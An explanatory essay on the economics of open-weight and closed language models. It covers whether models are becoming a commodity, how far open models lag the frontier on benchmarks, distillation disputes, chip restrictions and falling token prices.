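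SemiAnalysis also disagreed with the memo, and said so in its preface. It explained why that August in *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), a long article on computing power. Patel and Nishball wrote that a handful of firms had more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, while start-ups and open-source researchers struggled with far fewer. They said many of these researchers relied on Meta for base models and were wasting their time fine-tuning small models to climb leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. Patel and Nishball thought open projects could not compete with the large companies unless they changed course, for example by assembling clean training sets of more than 10 trillion tokens.

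This objection is stronger than Hassabis's because it concerns the supply of free weights, which depends on companies that own large numbers of chips and choose to publish their models.

Events have partly supported each side. Patel and Nishball dismissed European start-ups as uncompetitive, yet by early 2024 the French start-up Mistral had published a model that rivalled GPT-3.5-Turbo, according to Ng's *What If Large Language Models Become a Commodity?*. Sernau was right that open models would keep improving but wrong about which ones would matter. The memo recommended concentrating on models with fewer than 20 billion weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best closed models. It has 2.8 trillion weights, 140 times that limit, and was not made by stacking inexpensive updates on a laptop.

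### Who would profit instead?

Grogan (2026) makes the strongest form of the commodity argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, calling models "interchangeable inference engines". Grogan argues that open competition is pushing their price towards marginal cost while developers still have enormous fixed costs to cover. Anyone can copy weights in minutes, and a customer can switch suppliers in an afternoon. Grogan therefore expects the profit to go to companies with private data, long experience of running AI in demanding settings, and their customers' trust.

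Much of the argument depends on cost. Grogan compares R1's reported training cost of under $6 million with a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that leading models would each cost $5 billion to $10 billion to train by 2025 or 2026. The two numbers measure different things, because the $6 million covers the final training runs. Taboga notes that it leaves out earlier research and experiments, which also made up most of LLaMA's cost.

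GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the share of wrong answers fell by about three-quarters, from 56% to under 14%. Grogan gives GPT-3's score as roughly 70%, which was the score of the later GPT-3.5, and also uses the smaller rise to argue that progress was slowing. Grogan's better argument is that the methods behind DeepSeek's efficiency were public and others could use them. Kimi K3's results, four months after Grogan's paper, fit this argument well.

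Other writers expected the profit to go elsewhere. Two goods are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Chips are a complement to models, and Rickard suggested in 2022 that if models became a commodity, the hardware to run them would set companies apart. Patel and Nishball likewise saw the whole industry, from Meta to the smallest start-ups, as sending money to Nvidia. Ng thought the best opportunities were in applications. Ng also expected Amazon, Google and Microsoft to do well enough by renting out whichever models were popular, and saw the most danger for start-ups that had spent heavily on training.

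Share prices give some idea of what investors believed. Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% between 24 and 27 January 2025, after R1's release, apparently because investors reasoned that if a good model took so little computing, the industry would need fewer chips. Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline over the next eighteen months, which is consistent with Rickard's reasoning. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly develop models, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but have other large businesses, fell 0.7% and 1.3%.

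Ng's argument predicts that pattern, but the data are weak. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and the second also saw a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not attribute the price changes to the releases alone.

Taboga concludes that open weights move profit around the industry without eliminating it. Customers usually buy a whole service, including a contract they trust, connections to software they already use and enough computers to handle their requests, none of which come with the weights. After Kimi K3's release, Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted one.

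### Three versions of the claim

"Language models are a commodity" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Running a given open model is a commodity | Several hosts can run the same weights equally well |
| A given level of ability becomes a commodity after some months | Open models keep catching up with older closed ones |
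| The frontier is a commodity | Several sellers offer results as good as the best available |

Hosting a given open model is the part of the market closest to a commodity business, since every host has the same weights. Hosts can still differ in speed and reliability, and some may quantize the model more than others. They can compete this way even when the model is mediocre. In 2022, any number of hosts could have sold GPT-NeoX's output at cost, and customers with harder problems would still have paid OpenAI for GPT-3.

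A level of ability becomes a commodity when open models reach it and many hosts can supply it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* gives the example of GPT-3.5, which Meta's Llama 3 models with 70 billion weights equalled or surpassed. A company could run one of these models on eight A100 GPUs for about $15,000 a month. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 by then, so GPT-3.5's abilities had become widely available while those of the most advanced models had not.

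Frontier models are a commodity only if buyers can get the best results from competing sellers at the same time. Kimi K3 came close, ranking third at its release on an index of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was not cheap. Moonshot had yet to publish the weights, so no other host could offer it for less, and Taboga describes it as a near-frontier model with a price to match.

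Models could also become a commodity without open weights, if several closed developers matched one another and started a price war. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) argues that models are now a commodity, and notes that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% and that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August 2026 to the mid-40s. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that AI companies are shifting their focus from having the best model to competing on cost. These reports suggest that cheaper models now suffice for a growing share of work. That supports the claim about a given level of ability, but it is little evidence of whether the best models are interchangeable, since a buyer who uses a cheap model for routine work may still insist on a particular one for a hard problem.

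### What is a better model worth?

How much a buyer will pay for a better model depends on how much mistakes cost the buyer. For example, if an open model completed 80% of a company's tasks correctly, a closed model completed 90%, and each failure took $20 of staff time to fix, the closed model would save the company an average of $2 in staff time per task.

Over 100 tasks, the open model fails 20 times, which costs $400, and the closed model fails 10 times, which costs $200. The closed model saves the company $200, or $2 a task, so the company should be willing to pay up to $2 more per task for it. If each failure costs only 10 cents, the saving is one cent a task. In general,

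highest premium per task = (open model's failure rate − closed model's failure rate) × cost of a failure.

Suppose the open model costs 5 cents a task. The closed model's developer could charge the first company up to $2.05, or 41 times as much, but the second no more than 6 cents. The two models are therefore close to a commodity for the second company but very different products for the first. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes a similar split, in which closed models attract high-value tasks and open ones handle large volumes of cheaper work.

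The example also shows how open models can hold down closed models' prices even if few customers switch. The closed model's developer cannot charge more than the open model's price plus the premium, so each cut in the open model's price lowers that limit. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* likewise attributes the effect of open weights to the credible threat of switching.

The premium is smaller if the buyer can recognise a failure immediately and try again. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected cost of a correct answer by dividing the price of an attempt by its chance of success. At 5 cents an attempt and an 80% success rate, the open model in the example costs 6.25 cents per correct answer. The closed model costs the same per correct answer at about 5.6 cents an attempt, so it is worth only 0.6 cents more. This assumes attempts are independent, which is optimistic,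 because a model that gets a problem wrong once may well get it wrong again.

Erol and colleagues also calculated such costs for real models in early 2025, allowing the buyer to hire a human expert for any problem where that was cheaper. Adding two-digit numbers cost about $0.00005 per problem with Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B and about $0.02 with OpenAI's o1, some 400 times as much. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 was cheaper, at $8.07 compared with $14.57 for DeepSeek-R1, because a wrong answer there often meant paying an expert. But R1 was cheaper on another hard test, the competition mathematics problems in the MATH-500 set, at $0.21 per problem compared with $0.50 for o1-mini, the cheapest closed model.

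The premium shrinks as the open model improves. If the closed model in the invented example stays at 90%, the numbers are as follows.

| Open model's success rate | Premium if a failure costs $20 | Premium if a failure costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.00 | 1 cent |
| 85% | $1.00 | 0.5 cents |
| 88% | $0.40 | 0.2 cents |
| 90% | Nothing | Nothing |

Closed models also improve. Suppose instead that their developers halve the failure rate every year and that open models always follow a year behind. After one year, the closed model succeeds 95% of the time and the open one 90%, so if each failure costs $20, the premium is $1. After two years the rates are 97.5% and 95%, and the premium is 50 cents. The closed model is still a year ahead, but its premium on this job keeps shrinking because both models now do it well.

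A developer can keep charging a high premium if its newer models can do work that open models cannot yet do. Suppose each failure on such a job costs $500 in staff time. If the closed model succeeds half the time and the open model one time in ten, the closed model is worth up to $200 more per attempt. Open models may reach the same level within a year or so, and the premium on that job will then start to fall too. By then the developer needs to have earned enough to pay for the training and moved on to harder work that customers also want.

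## How far behind are open-weight models?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model scored about as well on an index of general ability as the best closed model of three months earlier. Other estimates of the gap range from two to ten months, because researchers choose different tests and measure the gap in different ways. The gap limits how long a closed model's premium can last.

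### How to measure a gap in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first version of GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch measures how far open models lag by looking up when closed models passed the best open model's score.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. That is above GPT-5, from August 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. If no other closed model passed 151.6 before Gemini 3 Pro, K2.6 was five months behind at release. The gap then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared. Measuring the gap just after an open release therefore makes it look shorter than it usually is.

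Epoch AI avoids this by averaging the gap over every day in a period. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average gap was four months. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated an average of three months since January 2023.

The four-month figure uses a lenient definition of catching up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, even if it was probably still worse. When Epoch instead required a higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

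Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found that open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the strict estimate than to the headline one.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models, but this gap is not the same as the one between open and closed models. Before mid-2024 the best open models were mostly American or European, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

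### Public and private tests

The choice of tests affects the answer even more than the statistics do. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, made after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, recorded when the first closed model and the first open model passed each score threshold. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

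The most likely reason is that public test questions get into training. A developer may collect them by accident with other web pages, or may keep adjusting a model until it does well on commonly reported tests. Either way, the model's score rises more than its general ability. Developers of closed models can do this too, so the difference between the two gaps suggests that developers of open models do it more. Epoch gives the same reason why its own estimate may be too low.

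Private tests have their own biases, though. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the supposedly private questions in one mathematics test. Both problems would exaggerate the gap, so the true figure for general ability may lie between the two results.

The measured gap between open-weight models and the leader depends on the tests used. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it came within three points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on this version, 12 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Moonshot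 had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that the best models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32.

Leaked questions cannot explain all of that change, because Artificial Analysis also changed the kinds of task. It gave 15% of the weight to a new test of scientific work, and science is one of K3.1 Pro's weakest areas. Moonshot's own comparison, reproduced by Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, includes these scores:

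| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding projects (SWE-Marathon) | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Financial documents (OfficeQA Pro v2) | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| 3D reconstruction (BenchCAD) | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

Franzen warns that the conditions varied, so differences of a few points mean little. The 25-point difference from Opus 5.5 in science is much harder to dismiss. If that difference were the same in Artificial Analysis's tests, the science test would account for almost 4 of the 12 points. Open models don't lose on every private test, however. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 coding tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

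Open models may trail closed ones by more in practical work than on benchmarks. Researchers at Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. The trial was small and limited to one employer, but developers could not have prepared their models for its tasks.

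### Cybersecurity and other specific skills

Researchers have measured the gap most closely in cybersecurity, where it also indicates how long defenders have before attackers can run similar models without restrictions. In October 2026, the gap on Epoch's cybersecurity index was six to seven months, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between the 157 that GPT-5.4 scored in March and the 162 that GPT-5.5 scored in April. By October the leading closed models were at 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

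The UK's AI Security Institute had found a slightly smaller gap a few months earlier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests.

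It warned, however, that this might not last, because two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had just made unusually large advances. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations. Five months after that announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Their comparison is about the kinds of task both models can do, and Mythos Preview is still five points ahead on Epoch's index.

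The lag is similar in visual reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind.

### After the autumn 2026 releases

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, which takes into account OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed to compare models released at different times. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open weights.

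| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The open model K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so open models were then 93 days behind, counting from Claude Fable 5.1's release.

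In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to the gaps on the Intelligence Index and extended it until it reached zero, around 3 December 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that the gap on that index had fallen steeply, from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. But the decline did not continue to zero, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been growing since January 2025.

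The same gap in days can also mean a larger difference in ability when the best closed models improve faster. By Raschka's figures, the best closed score rose 14 points in 84 days between June and September, from about 323 to 337, then another 31 points, to 368, in the 69 days before Fable 5.2's release. K3.1 Pro's 93-day gap in December therefore represents more progress than a gap of the same length would have in summer.

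All these estimates measure the gap from the date a closed developer releases a model. Raschka counts only public models, which excludes Mythos Preview, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Comparing public models is right for customers, who cannot buy private ones, but all the estimates probably understate how far ahead the laboratories are in research.

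### Two times the gap seemed to close

DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasoned step by step, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview had done the same since 12 September 2024, which is the source of Raschka's 130 days. A month before R1, the best open model was DeepSeek's V3, which was level with Claude 3 Opus, then almost ten months old. R1 therefore cut the gap by more than half in a few weeks.

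R1 did not catch up with OpenAI's best model. On the October 2025 version of Epoch's index, an improved R1 from May 2025 scores 139.6, a point below the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. By May, OpenAI also had o3, which scores 144.2. R1 also had less practical effect than its fame suggested. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but they contrast R1 with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which they consider capable of much of the coding work that made Anthropic so much money.

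Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. Unlike LLaMA, K3 consists partly of many separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, uses 104 billion weights for each token. That is less than 4% of its 2.8 trillion weights, so each token takes far less computation than the model's size suggests, although the computer still has to store all the weights.

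K3 did well even on private questions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents from thousands of files. K3 met 51% of the grading criteria, behind Claude Fable 5 with 56% but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 42%. On the firm's general index, K3 was level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April, which fits Raschka's estimate of 95 days.

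Of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published K3's scores, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A developer can choose tests that suit its model, so K3's losses to Fable 5 are more informative than its wins. K3's averages also hid a large weakness in long command-line tasks. When Artificial Analysis later tested these tasks with Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3 scored 13%. Three months of further work on the same model removed most of this weakness, and the resulting K3.1 Pro scored 67%.

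### How followers catch up

Followers can skip some of the experiments and failures, which can cost more than the final training run, as they did with LLaMA. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5 and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If both estimates are right, Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing as OpenAI.

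DeepSeek and Moonshot publish papers describing their methods, so a rival can adopt a design without trying the alternatives. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Sernau complained in the Google memo, although nobody has measured how much of the catching up this explains.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, is the most disputed method. The LLaMA chatbots of 2023 showed that it works best for narrow tasks. For example, a company with a strong base model can collect a closed model's step-by-step solutions to programming problems, keep those that pass a test and train its model on them. The closed model's developer has already paid to find out how to solve such problems.

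### How much does distillation explain?

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using it to build competitors.

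People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

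According to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to combat it. Chinese companies then released no flagship models for about two months, and some observers concluded that the companies could not make progress without copying.

佘 argues that K3.1 Pro refutes this, because Moonshot improved its model while the defences were in place. Moonshot also denied that K3 was a copy and credited its progress to new designs, including a different attention mechanism and a new method of adjusting weights during training. These designs may well explain why K3 trained efficiently, but a company can use both original designs and distilled data. K3.1 Pro is also weak evidence about the defences, since Moonshot could have trained it on output collected before they took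 effect. Models trained from scratch in 2027 will be a better test. If distillation was the main cause, they should fall further behind on the skills that are easiest to copy through distillation, such as coding.

### Computing power

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. More computing power lets a company train larger models and lets its researchers try more ideas before they commit to one.

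Those shares describe where the chips are, but Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

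Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027.

Computing power explains only part of the gap. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres and faces no such restrictions, yet its open model Ergo was 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. A company with plenty of chips may still lack the right methods or staff, or may not want to give away its best model.

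Slower releases could widen the gap. Suppose one developer makes all the best open models, and each is two months behind when it comes out. With a release every six months, the gap grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, and averages five. With a release every twelve months, it grows from two to fourteen and averages eight. With fewer chips, each new model could also start further behind. Releases by other developers would shorten the wait somewhat, but several of the strongest developers are Chinese and face the same rule.

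## What has happened to prices?

The price of a given level of model ability has fallen by a factor of three to thirty a year since 2023, depending on how researchers measure it. But customers moved to better models, so the average price they paid per token did not fall in 2025. In August 2026 DeepSeek, the best-known supplier of cheap open models, raised its prices.

### What a buyer pays for

Sellers quote a price per million tokens, with one rate for input (the text the customer sends) and another for output (the text the model writes). Output costs more because the model produces it one token at a time but can process a whole prompt in a single pass. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the median output price was three times the input price.

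OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, a 20,000-token document costs 20 cents to send, and a 1,000-token answer costs 5 cents. If the model first writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output, the total rises from 25 cents to 70 cents.

Agents, which work through a job in many steps, use far more tokens because each step's input includes everything that came before. If a job takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long, but the inputs total 2.55 million tokens. At $10 per million, they would cost $25.50. Sellers therefore offer a lower rate for cached input, which is text they have already processed and stored. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text for Astra and $1 per million to reuse it, which reduces the input cost to $3.70.

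A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task if it uses more tokens. If one model charges $4 per million output tokens and needs 20,000 to solve a problem, the solution costs 8 cents. A model that charges $10 per million but needs only 5,000 costs 5 cents. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI promotes the model partly on these grounds, saying it finishes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

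### Why estimates of the fall differ

Published estimates of the fall range from 60-fold to 1,000-fold. They cover different periods, so the yearly rates are easier to compare.

| Source | What it compares | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level, input only | About 1,000-fold in 2 years | 32-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a fixed test score, 2024–2025 | – | 5- to 10-fold |
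| Du | GPT-3 in 2020 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, input only | 600-fold in under 5 years | 4-fold |
| Mozilla | Cheapest GPT-4-class model, input and output combined | About 60-fold in 45 months | 3-fold |

Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on Artificial Analysis's index and tracked the lowest price in each group. That price may belong to a small model that does well on the index's tests but less well on other tasks. GPT-4's input price at launch was $30 per million tokens, so a 1,000-fold fall from there means a price of about 3 cents.

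*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compared GPT-3, at $60, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 10 cents. Gemini is much the better model, so the price of GPT-3's ability must have fallen more than 600-fold. Du also fitted trends within price tiers and found that prices halved every 1.1 years among models under 50 cents. But when a model's successor becomes cheap enough, it moves into a lower tier, so trends within tiers hide much of the fall in prices.

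The 60-fold fall reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is based on list prices and combines input with output. Its starting date is odd, because 45 months before September 2026 is December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out. OpenAI's own prices show a larger fall. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model of summer 2026, as comparable to the best models of a year earlier, which were well beyond GPT-4. Luna's successor costs 10 cents per million input tokens, 1/300 of GPT-4's launch price, which is about a fivefold fall each year.

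Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, come closest to measuring the price of a task. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price for those tokens, so a model that reasons at length counts as more expensive. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. These rates are uncertain, with a 90% range of 2.4 to 11.5 for the science questions.

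Prices also fell unevenly. The price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A new ability starts out expensive and its price drops quickly, which leaves little room for later falls.

### The average buyer did not pay less

Throughout 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, with no lasting decline. These averages exclude discounts for cached input. Demirer and colleagues attribute the flat prices to a shift towards better models. Over the year, the median score of the models used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis's index, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

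Buyers who wanted the best results paid more over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If each token becomes ten times cheaper but the best model needs a hundred times as much computing, the best answer costs ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

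Customers also used many more tokens. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, OpenRouter handled 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026, and agents account for much of the increase. Total spending can therefore rise steeply even as the price of any given ability falls sharply.

### Competition among hosts

Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. Most of the new hosts offered open models. The count is cumulative, so it includes any host that has since left.

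Only a few open models had more than 20 hosts. In the month to 6 December 2025, 14 open models had at least ten hosts, while 137 had only one. Even when anyone is free to run a model, a host will do so only if it expects enough customers.

Prices changed more often where hosts competed. Weighted by use, open models changed price in 10.5% of weeks and closed ones in 0.9%. Closed models usually kept their launch price until a new version replaced them, and they cost nearly the same from every authorised seller. Open models' prices mostly fell gradually, though Gundlach and colleagues noticed that an old model can become more expensive when its cheapest hosts drop it.

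Prices for identical weights varied widely between hosts, so hosting was not a perfect commodity business. For some models, the standard deviation of prices was 1.7 times the average. Speed also varied, with 14% of hosts generating tokens at more than five times the rate of the slowest host of the same model. Faster hosts tended to charge more, but Demirer and colleagues judged the price spread too large for quality to explain easily.

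When a host cut its price for a model by 1%, its sales of that model rose by only about 1.1%, far less than they would in a market like wheat. The estimate comes from daily price changes, so it misses customers who take months to switch, and some of the increase comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host automatically. Still, the estimate suggests that hosts have some power over their prices even when they all run the same weights.

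### How much cheaper were open models?

Demirer and colleagues compared the input prices of 152 models in December 2025 and found that open models cost 87% to 90% less than closed ones, after adjusting for test scores. These prices are per token, so the saving is smaller if an open model needs more tokens for the same job. Test scores may also miss differences that buyers care about, which would help explain why some still choose the more expensive models.

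The discount for open-weight models is smaller at the top of the market. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that Kimi K3 scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 30% as much.

### How much did open weights cause?

Prices can fall because software needs less computing, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept smaller profits. To separate these, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that open models sell for close to what they cost to run, so that any fall in their price reflects better technology. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, and dividing that out leaves the effect of software. If prices across the whole market fell faster than open models' prices, the difference should reflect shrinking profit margins:

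total fall = software × chips × margins.

Their yearly rates for models that offered the best score for their price give these factors:

| Test | Total fall | Software | Chips | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Better software was the largest factor on both tests. The margin figures are much less certain, because the ranges for the whole market and for open models overlap on both. Competition might have contributed nothing, or several times the amount in the table.

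Some of the software gain comes from shifting spending from running models to training them, as with LLaMA. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that distillation has the same effect. Cutting the computation for each answer by a factor of ten takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training computation.

None of this isolates the effect of open weights. The margins factor includes pressure from rival closed laboratories, which would have competed anyway, but the software factor includes methods that spread because open developers published them. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which cuts the computation about 18-fold, and DeepSeek published the design. Open weights could therefore have lowered prices either more or less than the margins column suggests.

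### Do open releases trigger price cuts elsewhere?

Du makes the stronger claim that each major open release "triggers measurable price reductions in closed-source competitors". Du did not carry out the analysis needed to test this, which would involve listing the open releases, recording closed models' prices in the weeks before and after each one, and comparing the changes with those in ordinary weeks.

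Du tested whether and when the price trend changed by comparing the fit of one line through all the prices with the fit of separate lines before and after a given date. Du tried each date in turn and found that separate lines improved the fit most at 1 May 2024, with a test statistic of 5.74. Du reports a probability of 0.005 that chance would produce a break this strong, but that figure is valid only for a date chosen in advance. For a search across dates, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 5.9, so the result narrowly misses it.

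Even if the break is real, its cause is unclear. DeepSeek released its open model V2 that month at 14 cents per million input tokens, but OpenAI also released GPT-4o, which matched GPT-4's ability for $5 instead of $30. The sample has only 60 prices, 16 of them from before the break, and it mixes different models from different companies.

Other data count against the claim as Du puts it. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a closed model changing its price between April 2024 and November 2025, a period that included the releases of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and many other open models. If closed developers responded, they did so mainly through the prices of new models. Eleven days after R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI launched o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1. But four weeks later it launched GPT-4.5 at $75. R1 may have pushed down the price of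 small reasoning models, but it did not stop OpenAI from charging a high price for a large model.

### The cuts of summer 2026

In summer 2026, closed developers did change the prices of existing models, and they did so within weeks of Kimi K3's release.

| Model | Date | Old price (input / output) | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 July | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
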